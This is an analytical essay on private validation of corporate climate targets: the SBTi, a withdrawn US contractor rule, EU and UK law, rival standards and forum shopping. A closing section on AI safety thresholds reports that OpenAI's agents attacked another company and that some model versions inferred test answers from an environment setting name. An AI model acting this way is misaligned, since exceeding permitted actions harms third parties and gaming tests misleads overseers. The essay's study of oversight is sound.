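A company can ignore the SBTi without breaking any law. A government could change that by requiring the SBTi's approval, and in November 2022 the United States proposed to do so for its largest contractors. Other governments test companies' climate promises in ways that give a private body less power.

### Four ways to rely on a private body

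| What the government does | Example | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Names one validator in a rule | The US proposal of 2022 | The SBTi's approval |
| Requires checks by any independent expert | EU Directive 2024/825 on consumer claims | An expert's regular checks of its plan |
| Accepts a private label as proof | EU Directive 2014/24 on public procurement | The label or an equivalent |
| Promotes a validator without legal effect | The Japanese environment ministry's guide to the SBTi's procedure | Nothing |

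EU Directive 2024/825, which applies from 27 September 2026, covers what companies tell consumers. A company that advertises a future result, such as net zero by 2040, needs public commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and the findings must be available to consumers. The directive doesn't name the SBTi or any other body.

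SBTi approval alone probably wouldn't satisfy this law, because SBTi reviewers don't judge whether a company's plan is realistic. But the law sets no minimum emissions cut. A company that promised only a 10% cut could comply if its plan was sound and it advertised no more than that, whereas the SBTi would refuse the target.

Under the EU's procurement directive, a public buyer can ask for a particular label as proof that a product meets its environmental requirements, but it must accept equivalent labels. The requirements have to concern what is being purchased, so the buyer can't demand that bidders have a general environmental policy. A label for low-carbon steel could fit these rules, but SBTi approval probably wouldn't because it covers a whole company.

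The United Kingdom checks its suppliers' climate commitments without a private validator. Since 2021, companies bidding for central government contracts worth more than £5 million a year have had to publish a carbon reduction plan and commit to net zero by 2050 for their UK operations. The government wrote these requirements, and the buyer checks that the plan meets them. This prevents a private body from excluding a company, but the rules don't require anyone to judge whether the company's cuts before 2050 are large enough.

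### The US contractor proposal

The American proposal began in 2021, when President Biden issued an executive order directing the council that writes federal procurement rules to consider making major suppliers disclose their emissions and set science-based targets. That December, the White House budget office told the council to use existing private systems, including the SBTi's criteria "or equivalents". The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2022), dropped the equivalents and allowed only the SBTi to validate targets.

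A company's duties depended on how much federal contract money it had received in the previous year.

| Federal contracts in the previous year | Companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million to $50 million | 4,413 | Report scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| More than $50 million, small businesses | 389 | Report scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| More than $50 million, all others | 964 | Also report scope 3 emissions and climate risks through CDP, and have a target validated by the SBTi |

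The rule exempted universities, state governments and some other bodies. Nonprofit organizations didn't need targets. A parent company could get approval for its subsidiaries, so the agencies expected only 793 submissions from the 964 companies in the last row.

The targets would have become compulsory two years after the final rule. From then on, an official awarding a contract would have had to presume that a major contractor without a validated target was not "responsible", which normally rules out an award. The contractor could have overcome this presumption only by showing that the cause was beyond its control, documenting substantial efforts to comply, and publicly committing to comply within a year.

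The agencies estimated that the whole rule would cost companies $605 million in the first year and $443 million in each later year. The SBTi would have received about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the later annual cost, for validating 793 companies at $9,500 each every five years. Most of the money would have gone to employees and consultants who compiled the figures.

The agencies had good reasons to choose one established validator. The SBTi already had a working review process, and more than 3,600 companies had committed to set targets through it. The agencies allowed three minutes for an official to check most contractors' statements, which is possible only if someone else has already judged the target. Using a single validator also stops contractors from choosing the most lenient one.

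The potential effect was also large. The federal government spent more than $650 billion on contracts in 2020, and the agencies calculated that major contractors accounted for about 69% of its supply-chain emissions. In *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement*, Foushee (2023), the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees holding a congressional hearing, made the general argument that spending taxpayers' money wisely depends on fully informed, science-based decisions.

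### Objections to the proposal

The most important objection concerned who would control the requirement. In its *AIA Comments* (2023), the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents more than 300 aerospace and defense companies, objected that the SBTi could change its criteria without the public notice and comment that federal agencies must provide. It didn't want an international body to influence who could build American military equipment. ACEC, a trade group for engineering firms, raised a similar concern in its comments (2023) about delegation to the SBTi and later changes to the SBTi's standards.

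Aerospace companies also had a practical problem estimating their scope 3 emissions, which include the fuel their jets burn after they are sold. A fighter jet can fly for more than 30 years. To estimate its fuel use, the manufacturer would need to know how often it would fly and on what missions, and the Defense Department was unlikely to share that information. A reviewer at the SBTi could therefore find a gap in the company's emissions inventory that the company had no lawful way to fill.

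The association doubted that the SBTi could review nearly 1,000 new targets in two years. That objection now looks weaker, because the number of companies with validated targets rose by about 2,800 in 2025 alone. But many of those were small companies on the simpler route, and in mid-2024 larger companies still waited more than three months on average for a result.

The main alternative was for the government to write exact criteria for the targets. Contractors would then certify their own compliance, or a defense procurement agency would check it. Government criteria would have addressed the complaint about unaccountable rule-making, but self-certification would have removed the independent judgment that made validation worthwhile. The government could instead have written the criteria and hired the SBTi or others to apply them.

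Business groups also attacked the legal basis of the rule. Durbin (2023), in *US Chamber Commerce Comments FAR Proposal 2 13 2023*, makes three legal arguments that would lead to different results:

- Congress authorized procurement rules to make government purchasing economical and efficient, and climate policy is outside that purpose.
- The rule would violate free speech by compelling contractors to speak about a disputed public issue.
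- The government may not hand its rule-making power to private organizations.

Only the last argument depends on the validator being private. If a court had accepted the first argument, the rule would have failed even with federal officials writing the criteria and reviewing the targets.

The Supreme Court rejected a private-delegation challenge to a telephone subsidy fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. A private company helped to run the fund, but the federal regulator kept the final say. The contractor rule would have been harder to defend because it gave nobody in government the task of approving the SBTi's criteria or reviewing its refusals, although officials could excuse a contractor or waive the requirement.

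Congressional Republicans made the same complaint in stronger terms. A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2023) calls the SBTi a "single source vendor" for all federal contractors. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, alleged "unconstitutional outsourcing of congressional authority", according to Ripon Advance. Defense Daily reported that committee Republicans also pointed out that the executive order hadn't called for validation by a private international body. The order asked only for science-based targets.

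The government made the dispute worse by explaining poorly how it had chosen the SBTi. According to a later letter from the House Science Committee, staff of a White House environmental council said four times that the council's involvement was limited to a 2021 policy memorandum. Documents then showed that its involvement went further, and two Democrats on the committee asked the council to correct the record. The government could have defended its choice better by publishing a comparison of possible validators than by explaining the choice later.

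The same letter cites the SBTi's certificate of incorporation, dated 26 June 2023. When the agencies proposed to rely on the SBTi, it was still a partnership of four organizations, with no separate legal identity, board of its own or published accounts. Their proposal would have given it power over billions of dollars in contracts.

### Companies the validator wouldn't accept

The SBTi stopped accepting targets from most fossil fuel companies in March 2022, eight months before the proposal. Lucas and his colleagues raised this in a letter quoted by OK Energy Today in *Rep. Lucas tells Biden administration “not so fast” about your ESG moves* (2023), warning that oil and gas companies might be unable to do business with the government without a waiver.

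The text of the rule largely supports them. Suppose an oil producer sells the military $200 million of fuel a year. It could show that its failure to get a target approved was beyond its control, and perhaps that it had tried. But it couldn't honestly promise to comply within a year, because the SBTi wouldn't review its target. For the same reason, a one-year waiver for companies working toward compliance wouldn't help.

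The producer would therefore have needed a waiver for an emergency, national security or another "mission essential" purpose. The military could presumably have granted one for its fuel, but a civilian agency buying heating oil would have had a weaker case for doing so.

The SBTi's policy of not validating oil companies was reasonable for a voluntary scheme. Applied to procurement, it could have shut those companies out of federal contracts, although neither the SBTi nor the government had decided that this should happen. A government that adopts a validator's decisions also needs its own rule for companies the validator won't assess.

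### Withdrawal

Congress delayed the rule before the agencies could finish it. According to Ripon Advance, which cites a letter from Lucas and a colleague, the defense spending law for 2024 postponed enforcement through the end of that year. The law also banned enforcement against "nontraditional" defense contractors, a category meant to attract companies that do little military work.

The agencies withdrew the proposal on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In their Federal Register notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), they said they didn't have enough time to finish it before he left, given the many comments and the policy issues they raised. They added that industry practice was changing and that governments had adopted differing disclosure rules since 2022.

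The agencies didn't concede that relying on the SBTi was unlawful, and no court had to decide the question. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether such a rule could survive a legal challenge. It is better evidence about the politics, because after more than two years the agencies still hadn't finished a rule that depended on a private foreign validator.

The proposal still affects the debate. In a May 2026 statement, *SST Leaders Request EPA Briefing on Foreign-Originated Environmental Frameworks*, the leaders of the House Science Committee cite it as part of a "systematic transfer of American regulatory authority" to international bodies.

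### When the private standard changes

A law can refer to a private standard in two ways. A fixed reference names a particular edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the government adopts them. With a dynamic reference, the legal requirement changes whenever the private body changes its standard.

The proposal for federal contractors named the 2004 edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard for emissions accounting and listed the later supplements. It also required the SBTi to have validated contractors' targets within the previous five calendar years, but it named no edition of the SBTi's criteria. The SBTi could therefore have changed what contractors had to promise without any decision by a federal agency.

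The proposed rule defined a science-based target by the Paris Agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. By the time of the proposal, the SBTi had tightened the criteria in its voluntary scheme, and most new targets had to be consistent with 1.5°C of warming. A contractor could have argued that its scope 1 target met the legal definition and still have been unable to get the SBTi's approval.

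Competing contractors could also have faced different requirements. Suppose the rule had taken effect and one company won approval under Version 1 in December 2027. That approval would have satisfied the government until the end of 2032. A competitor that applied in March 2028 would have had to use Version 2.0, which has different scope 3 rules and requires audited base-year data. The two could then have bid for the same contract in 2030 under different standards, though neither the government nor Congress had chosen that difference.

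A fixed reference avoids this problem, but it works better for a document than for a service. Anyone can keep using the 2004 accounting standard after its publisher replaces it. If the rule had required approval under the SBTi's 2022 criteria, contractors would have needed SBTi Services to keep reviewing targets under those criteria. SBTi Services plans to stop taking Version 1 submissions at the end of January 2028, after which the government would have had to update the rule, find another reviewer or excuse every new applicant.

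The government could review each new edition of the validator's standard before it became binding, while the validator kept the old one open. The SBTi published Version 2.0 about 19 months before Version 1 closes, which might be enough time for a quick review. It wouldn't have been enough for the contractor proposal, which was still unfinished after 26 months.

The delay could matter more in a law on auditing AI developers. If a validator tightened a safety threshold because of a newly discovered danger, developers could keep following the old one during the government's review. The law could let stricter criteria take effect immediately for a limited period but require approval before looser ones took effect. The government would keep control of the rule, and safety would depend less on how quickly officials worked.

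### Appeals and liability

The SBTi disclaims liability and warns that conforming to its standard doesn't establish compliance with the law. These terms make sense for a voluntary service, because a company that pays for a review can't expect the SBTi to answer for the company's compliance with environmental laws in every country where it operates.

Validation errors would be harder to accept if a public contract depended on the result. Suppose a reviewer misreads an aircraft manufacturer's emissions inventory and refuses its target, and the manufacturer then loses a $200 million contract. It could resubmit or complain to the SBTi, but the contract might go to another company before it got an answer.

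Even if the manufacturer had challenged the government's decision, it might never have gotten an independent review of the SBTi mistake that caused it. Under the proposed rule, the official awarding the contract had to ask whether the manufacturer had a validated target and, if not, whether it had an acceptable excuse. The procedure did not instruct the official to decide whether the SBTi had been wrong.

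Competitors would have had even less information, since they couldn't see a rival's submission. If the SBTi withdrew a wrongful approval years later, the rival might already have completed the contract.

Contractors carried more legal risk than the validator because they had to state in a federal database whether they had complied. Durbin warned that opponents could challenge such statements under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. He expected some companies to stop bidding rather than take that risk.

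Making the SBTi pay for its mistakes could distort its decisions, even though it would seem fairer. The $200 million contract in the example is about fourteen times the free reserves the SBTi held at the end of 2024. If a wrongful refusal could bankrupt the SBTi while a wrongful approval cost it almost nothing, reviewers would have a strong reason to approve doubtful targets.

A better arrangement would let refused companies appeal to the government. A small panel could examine the submission and the reviewer's reasons within a fixed period, and the company would stay eligible until the panel decided. This would cost public money and require officials who understood the criteria, but a government that makes a private reviewer's decision binding should be able to correct it.

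### The state attorneys general

The SBTi's legal troubles continued after the contractor proposal ended. On 28 July 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced subpoenas to the SBTi and CDP. In a statement titled *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel*, his office alleges that they may have broken consumer protection or antitrust laws by coercing companies to disclose private data and pay for access.

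Eleven days later, the attorneys general of 23 Republican-led states sent the SBTi a letter of concern, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Climate Cartel* (2025). A subpoena is a legal demand for information, and a letter of concern has even less force, so neither shows that the SBTi did anything wrong.

The consumer protection theory is that CDP and the SBTi misled people. Trellis' *Florida attorney general subpoenas CDP and SBTi* (2025) reports that investigators would examine whether the two organizations misrepresented the objectivity of their data to investors, and whether they sold services in return for better scores. The accusation about scores fits CDP better, because CDP grades companies, whereas the SBTi only approves or rejects targets. The SBTi started selling readiness assessments a year later, and that service could now attract a similar accusation.

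A regulator could also challenge the SBTi for describing its validation work as "robust verification". The regulator would have to show that the phrase misled people in a way the law forbids, but the SBTi could remove the risk by changing the wording.

Uthmeier also argued that the SBTi sells validation and then sends companies to CDP to report their progress. Ballotpedia's *Florida attorney general launches investigation of climate groups* quotes him calling this a "profit-driven feedback loop." CDP did help found the SBTi, but the two organizations separated before the investigation began, and companies can report their progress elsewhere. The American contractor proposal would have created a much stronger loop by requiring the same companies to use both.

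Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements and conduct that restrict competition. At the end of 2025, 61% of the S&P 500 had no validated target, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that companies are coerced into participating.

Pressure from customers is a more serious concern, especially from companies that use the supplier option in Version 2.0. If a small supplier's largest customer asked for an SBTi-approved target, the supplier might feel it had no choice, and SBTi Services would earn a fee. Version 2.0 reduces this concern by accepting other suitable targets, so a supplier doesn't necessarily have to pay the SBTi. This could help the SBTi defend itself, provided that customers accept the alternatives too.

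Crowell & Moring warn that state enforcement could also reach companies that adopt climate targets and firms that help set or validate them. Companies can avoid this risk by not applying for validation, so it could deter them even if the states never won a case. The number of companies with validated targets kept growing worldwide in the following year, though the total could hide a loss of interest in the United States.

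## Competition from other climate standards

A company that loses an SBTi commitment, or never wants the SBTi's approval, can still support its climate claims by signing a pledge, having an assessor score its strategy or following another standard. Some companies may do this to escape strict criteria, and others because the SBTi's criteria don't suit them.

### Standards, pledges and scores

The ACT Initiative grades companies' climate strategies rather than approving them. France's environment and energy agency, ADEME, developed it with CDP and launched it in 2015, according to ACT Initiative's *SBTi CNZ 2.0 Consultation* (2025). An assessor gives each company a performance score out of 100, a letter from A to E for its overall strategy, and a sign showing whether its rating is likely to rise or fall. The best result for a retailer under ACT Initiative's *ACT Retail* (2026) is 100A+.

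The Climate Pledge, which Amazon co-founded, is a promise to reach net zero by 2040. Trellis reports that the pledge isn't intended as a standard and sets no upper limit on offsets.

ISO is writing a full net-zero standard, ISO 14060. It opened a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026, and its national members could vote on it until 9 September (ISO, 2026). Consultancies disagree about when the final text will appear. Zevero's *ISO 14060* (2026) gives late 2026 or early 2027, and Verco's *ISO 14060* (2026) gives around May 2027. The standard was therefore probably still a draft in late November 2026.

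Under the draft, a company can make one of four claims: that it aspires to net zero, has a suitable transition plan, is making progress, or has reached net zero. A company at the aspiration stage is in much the same position as one with an SBTi commitment.

Reports conflict on who will judge these claims. Trellis' *ISO's new net zero standard is here* reports that companies will need independent verification. Linklaters' *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard*, a law firm's summary, reports that they can choose their own staff, a second party such as a customer, or an independent third party. ISO calls the draft "independently verifiable", which fits the Linklaters account better, since a claim can be verifiable without an outsider having checked it.

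| | SBTi, Version 2.0 | ACT | The Climate Pledge | ISO 14060, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Standard with its own validator | Scoring method | Pledge | Standard |
| Who judges | SBTi Services or another recognized body | A trained assessor | No outside approval of targets | The company, a second party or a third party |
| Scope 3 | Targets required from Category A companies | Part of the score | Left largely to the signatory | Covered |
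| Offsets | Don't count toward targets | ACT opposes counting them toward targets | Allowed without an upper limit | Don't count toward reduction targets |
| Delivery | Assessment at the end of each five-year target | Past results affect the score | Signatories report their emissions | Separate claims for progress and achievement |

No rival appears to approve nearly as many corporate climate targets as the SBTi. Cost is harder to compare, because only the SBTi sells a standard service at a list price. Under ISO's draft, a company would pay a verifier it hired, or only its own staff if it assessed itself. The SBTi's fees are too small to determine which standard a multinational chooses.

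An ACT assessment can require little from the company. In one round of assessments, large companies' reports under EU disclosure rules contained enough information for assessors to judge 91% of the performance score on average, up from 80% a year earlier, according to ACT Initiative. Assessors could therefore score most of a company's strategy even if it had never applied, and the company couldn't avoid this by choosing a more lenient assessor.

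### Carrefour after its commitment lapsed

Carrefour, the French supermarket group, was among the 239 companies that lost a net-zero commitment in March 2024. Trellis later reported that ACT had validated Carrefour's interim targets as consistent with 1.5°C, and that a review by the investor group Climate Action 100+ had found that the company's net-zero targets did not cover scope 3 emissions. At first glance, Carrefour appears to have moved to a less demanding validator.

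But Carrefour was still with the SBTi. In 2020 it had set SBTi-approved targets for all three scopes under the weaker "well below 2°C" goal. Carrefour (2024) told shareholders that it had applied to the SBTi for approval of a 1.5°C path to 2030. ACT Initiative's *Carrefour* (2025) credits the SBTi with validating the 2030 targets, whereas ACT scored the strategy behind them.

CITEPA, the French organization that carried out the ACT assessment, gave Carrefour 56 out of 100, with a B and a plus sign. Carrefour needed to cut 62 million tonnes between 2024 and 2030, and it admitted that it still had no measures for 17 million of them. SBTi Services would have had no grounds to reject the target because of that gap, so ACT was more demanding on this point.

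Carrefour's longer-term goal did omit scope 3 emissions. In 2021 the company announced that it would be carbon neutral by 2040 without making clear that it meant only scopes 1 and 2. Carrefour (2025) reports that these scopes account for about 1% of its emissions, so the promise excluded nearly all of them. Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 48% between 2019 and 2024, while scope 3 emissions rose by 7%.

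Carrefour may since have filled this gap. The *Memoria de Sostenibilidad Carrefour 2025* (2026), from its Spanish subsidiary Carrefour España, gives a net-zero date of 2040 for scopes 1 and 2 and 2050 for scope 3. It describes these goals as in line with a 1.5°C path that the SBTi validated. This wording leaves unclear whether the SBTi approved the 2050 goal itself or only the path to 2030.

Carrefour is a better example of how a choice of judges can matter. In November 2022 it announced that it would stop stocking the products of any of its 100 largest suppliers that did not have a third party certify a 1.5°C path by 2026. By the end of 2024, the SBTi had validated the paths of 53 of them. That year Carrefour began to accept ACT as equivalent and let suppliers choose between the two.

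The two results aren't naturally equivalent, because ACT gives a score out of 100 rather than a pass or fail. If Carrefour accepted any ACT score, a supplier with 20 could qualify. If it required 80, ACT might be the harder route, since Carrefour itself scored 56. Carrefour also has an interest in a low minimum score, which would help it meet its own supplier target.

### Unilever's definition of net zero

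Unilever had blamed its own lapse on the SBTi's definition of net zero. It told Trellis that it still planned to reach net zero by 2039 under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition. Unilever did not reply when Trellis asked how it interpreted the difference between the two definitions.

The likely difference is how much a company must cut before it can rely on removals. The Panel defines net zero as a balance between the emissions people cause and the removals they make over a given period. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes could reach that balance by cutting 50,000 and paying to remove the other 50,000. Under the SBTi's rules, it would have to cut about 90,000 and could use removals only for the last 10,000.

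The Panel's definition is scientifically respectable, but it was designed mainly for the whole world and sets no minimum emissions cut for a company. The Panel also doesn't review companies, so when Unilever appealed to that definition, it replaced the SBTi's judgment of Unilever's net-zero goal with its own. If ISO publishes its standard, companies that dislike the SBTi's definition will at least have another detailed one that outsiders can hold them to.

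### How an applicant chooses a certifier

The economics paper *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how people choose an outside certifier to persuade others that an idea or product is worth adopting. Its main examples are technology owners who go to a standard-setting organization. In the model, the owner picks a certifier, the certifier examines the product, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give the owner's interests relative to the users'.

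A company wants the most sympathetic certifier that its customers will still believe. As a simplified example, suppose a company's climate strategy is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 6 to a customer who relies on it. Neither the company nor its customers know the value before a certifier reviews the strategy. Customers will accept the company only if approved strategies are worth at least zero on average.

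| Lowest value the certifier approves | Chance of approval | Average value if approved | Do customers accept the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 88% | −1 | No |
| −6 | 75% | 0 | Just |
| −4 | 63% | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 38% | 3 | Yes |

The company should choose the certifier with a limit of −6. A more lenient one would probably approve the company, but customers wouldn't care about its approval. A stricter one would be more likely to refuse, and its approval would convince customers more than necessary.

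A company with a better reputation might have a strategy that customers expect to be worth between −2 and 10. The average is 4 before anyone has checked, so this company can use the most lenient certifier available, or none. The model therefore predicts that the applicants people trust least need the strictest certifier. For example, an oil producer would need approval from a body known for refusing companies like it, while a wind turbine manufacturer could manage with a pledge.

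All this depends on customers knowing which certifiers are strict. If they treated every approval in the table as equally good, the company would pick the certifier with a limit of −8, and its customers would be worse off for relying on the approval. They might later notice and stop trusting all approvals, including the strict certifier's. Carrefour accepted ACT and the SBTi as equivalent, so it took on the work of checking that they are.

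In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, Lerner and Tirole find that owners have to make more concessions to users when they have fewer certifiers to choose from. For a climate target, a concession might be including scope 3 emissions or giving up offsets. A second validator could therefore weaken targets even if the SBTi never changed its criteria.

In the model, users want an honest certifier because they suffer if they adopt a bad technology. Climate targets are different, because a customer that relies on a weak target suffers very little of the resulting damage. It may even prefer a lenient certifier if it has promised that a certain share of its suppliers will have approved targets. AI safety thresholds would have the same problem, because most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm wouldn't be its customers.

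### Whether companies chose an easier judge

If companies mainly wanted leniency, those that lost their SBTi commitments should have moved to weaker schemes. Consistent with this, few of the 239 companies went back for a net-zero target, and Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever were all signatories of The Climate Pledge. But they may have signed it before they lost their commitments, which would make it an additional promise rather than a replacement. The SBTi has also approved near-term targets for all three.

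Companies that use ACT don't appear to be abandoning the SBTi either. ACT Initiative's *Auchan* (2025), an assessment of another French retailer, also cites targets that the SBTi validated. Carrefour and Auchan used the SBTi to approve their targets and ACT to grade their strategies for reaching them.

The number of companies with SBTi-validated targets grew 40% in 2025, so many companies still want the SBTi's approval. Lerner and Tirole's model can explain this, since an applicant that needs to convince skeptical customers gains from using a certifier they recognize. But companies would also seek the SBTi's approval if its criteria had become easy to meet, so we can't tell from the growth alone whether they value its rigor or its leniency.

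The total can also rise while companies leave. The increase in 2025 was more than ten times the number of companies that had lost commitments in March 2024. Stone (2026), in *SBTi*, describes Asia as the new center of growth, so the worldwide figure is a poor guide to other regions.

A company that drops a climate claim isn't necessarily lowering its ambitions. John Lang argues in Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) that major companies are mostly withdrawing carbon-neutrality claims they couldn't support. If he is right, some of them are moving away from lenient labels. But Lang campaigns for climate targets, and his article doesn't follow individual companies from one certifier to another.

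No known study shows that leniency drove companies' choice between the SBTi and its rivals. Such a study would be hard to do because SBTi Services keeps refusals private. A company could have its target refused, get an ACT score the next year and present ACT as its first choice.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, analyze why certifiers keep refusals secret. Secrecy spares applicants embarrassment and helps a leading certifier compete with its rivals. When nobody can see which applicants the leading certifier refused, people may suspect that everyone with a lesser certificate was among them. A supplier that chose ACT because it wanted advice on its transition plan could therefore look as if the SBTi had refused it.

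Carrefour's suppliers would make a good test of whether companies choose a method because it is lenient. At the end of 2024, 47 of the largest 100 still lacked an approved path and could choose either ACT or the SBTi. Researchers could ask reviewers to judge each supplier under the method it hadn't chosen. If 20 suppliers picked ACT and 15 of them would have failed at the SBTi, while most of those that picked the SBTi would have done well under both, leniency would be a plausible explanation. If nearly all 20 would have passed at the SBTi, they must have chosen ACT for other reasons.

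### Whether rivals weaken criteria or improve them

Competition can weaken criteria because companies can put more pressure on a validator that needs their fees when they can go elsewhere. The SBTi already loosened some criteria in Version 2.0. If ISO's final standard lets companies judge their own claims, a company could leave the SBTi, avoid outside review, and still claim to follow an international standard.

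But a rival can also point out mistakes that a monopoly would have less reason to fix. ACT sent the SBTi detailed comments on the first draft of Version 2.0 in May 2025, and on most points it wanted stricter rules.

| What ACT asked for | What Version 2.0 requires |
|---|---|
| Progress reports at least once a year from Category A companies | Annual progress reports |
| An emissions level that puts any company in Category A, wherever it is | A 10,000-tonne limit, but only in high-income countries |
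| No counting of measures outside the value chain as cuts in scope 3 | Companies must describe shared measures as contributions, separately from their own cuts |
| A public "failed target" category | Publication of "relevant information", with no such category specified |

The SBTi moved toward ACT's position on the first three points. This doesn't prove that ACT's criticism caused the change, because others made similar criticisms. ACT also had a stake in the outcome, since it recommended its own planning method to the SBTi. It didn't always ask for stricter requirements, and it welcomed the end of the old minimum coverage for scope 3 targets because it considered that minimum very difficult or impossible to apply.

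ISO's draft may correct a more serious weakness. When the SBTi resets a company's target, the company never has to make up for its excess emissions. According to Verco, ISO would instead hold companies to a carbon budget that doesn't grow if they start late.

The rival standards are also becoming more closely linked. ISO's draft refers to the SBTi's standard, and Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* reports that ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol will merge their corporate accounting standards, with publication expected in late 2028. But in Sustainability Online's *ISO's Sergio Mujica on the role of international standards* (2026), ISO's secretary general concedes that different bodies' solutions aren't fully compatible.

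Common accounting rules would make it harder for a company to pick whichever method makes its emissions look lowest, and easier for customers to compare the targets that different bodies accept. They would also spread any mistake in the rules to every standard that uses them. It would therefore make sense for standards to share accounting rules but for several bodies to publish and criticize criteria for how ambitious targets must be. Letting applicants choose who applies the criteria is the greater danger, and a buyer that accepts ISO claims could avoid much of that danger by requiring an independent third party to check them.

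## Who judges AI safety thresholds now

AI developers write their own safety thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Outside testers supply some of the evidence for that decision, but very few outsiders have a formal say in writing the thresholds.

### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for cybersecurity, and a model that meets either one is Critical:

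- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later.

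OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

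OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

Outside evidence was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only these results could reasonably have concluded that Astra was still below Critical.

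The wording of the threshold could support that view, because it refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's experts describe attacks on two. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, although it meant delaying parts of Astra's development and limiting access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. This is some evidence that a developer can judge honestly against its own interest, though a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. OpenAI sensibly withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks because some systems may still be unpatched, but this prevents most outsiders from checking the finding.

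Crossing the threshold didn't prevent the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model, even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, made a recommendation on whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership judged that they were. The group relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of it.

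OpenAI also decided when to resume work it had paused. After its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back a larger training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, once it had met new security requirements it had set itself.

### Where the pass marks for biology come from

Astra stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. Nobody can measure this directly, so OpenAI uses four prediction tests and gives each an "indicative" pass mark.

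| What the model predicts | OpenAI's mark | Astra's best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These marks largely determine whether a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI set them. It introduced three of the four tests with Astra and chose their marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says the marks were difficult to set, calls them preliminary and expects to change them. If OpenAI had set the first mark at 0.50, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded it. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether exceeding the mark on one test out of four was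 enough to classify a model as Critical.

Astra also scored far below the marks on the two tests that OpenAI was retiring, so keeping them wouldn't have led to a worse result. OpenAI had a good reason to drop at least one of them. In that test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell them that only one would, but some interim versions inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment.

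An outside body could help more with setting the test scores that count as crossing a threshold than with wording the threshold itself, since nearly everyone would agree that a model shouldn't help an expert design a new pathogen. Whether a score of 0.60 on a test involving a gene-therapy virus indicates that ability is a technical question, and a panel could publish its reasons for choosing 0.50 or 0.70. At present, each company chooses the score that its own model has to stay below.

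### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but found that it doesn't reach CB-2.

In its published explanation, Anthropic attributes both conclusions to its own assessments and doesn't cite an outside body that confirmed the CB-2 finding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped test the earlier Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic lists that work under cyberattacks, a different risk.

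Anthropic's conclusions about two other models depend on its finding for Opus 5.5. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so it can't have reached CB-2 either. It applied similar reasoning to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which it evaluated for these risks only with automated tests, without human experts or participants. This reasoning saves a lot of work and is usually sound, but if Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, it may be wrong about all three. General capability is also an imperfect guide to specific dangers. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

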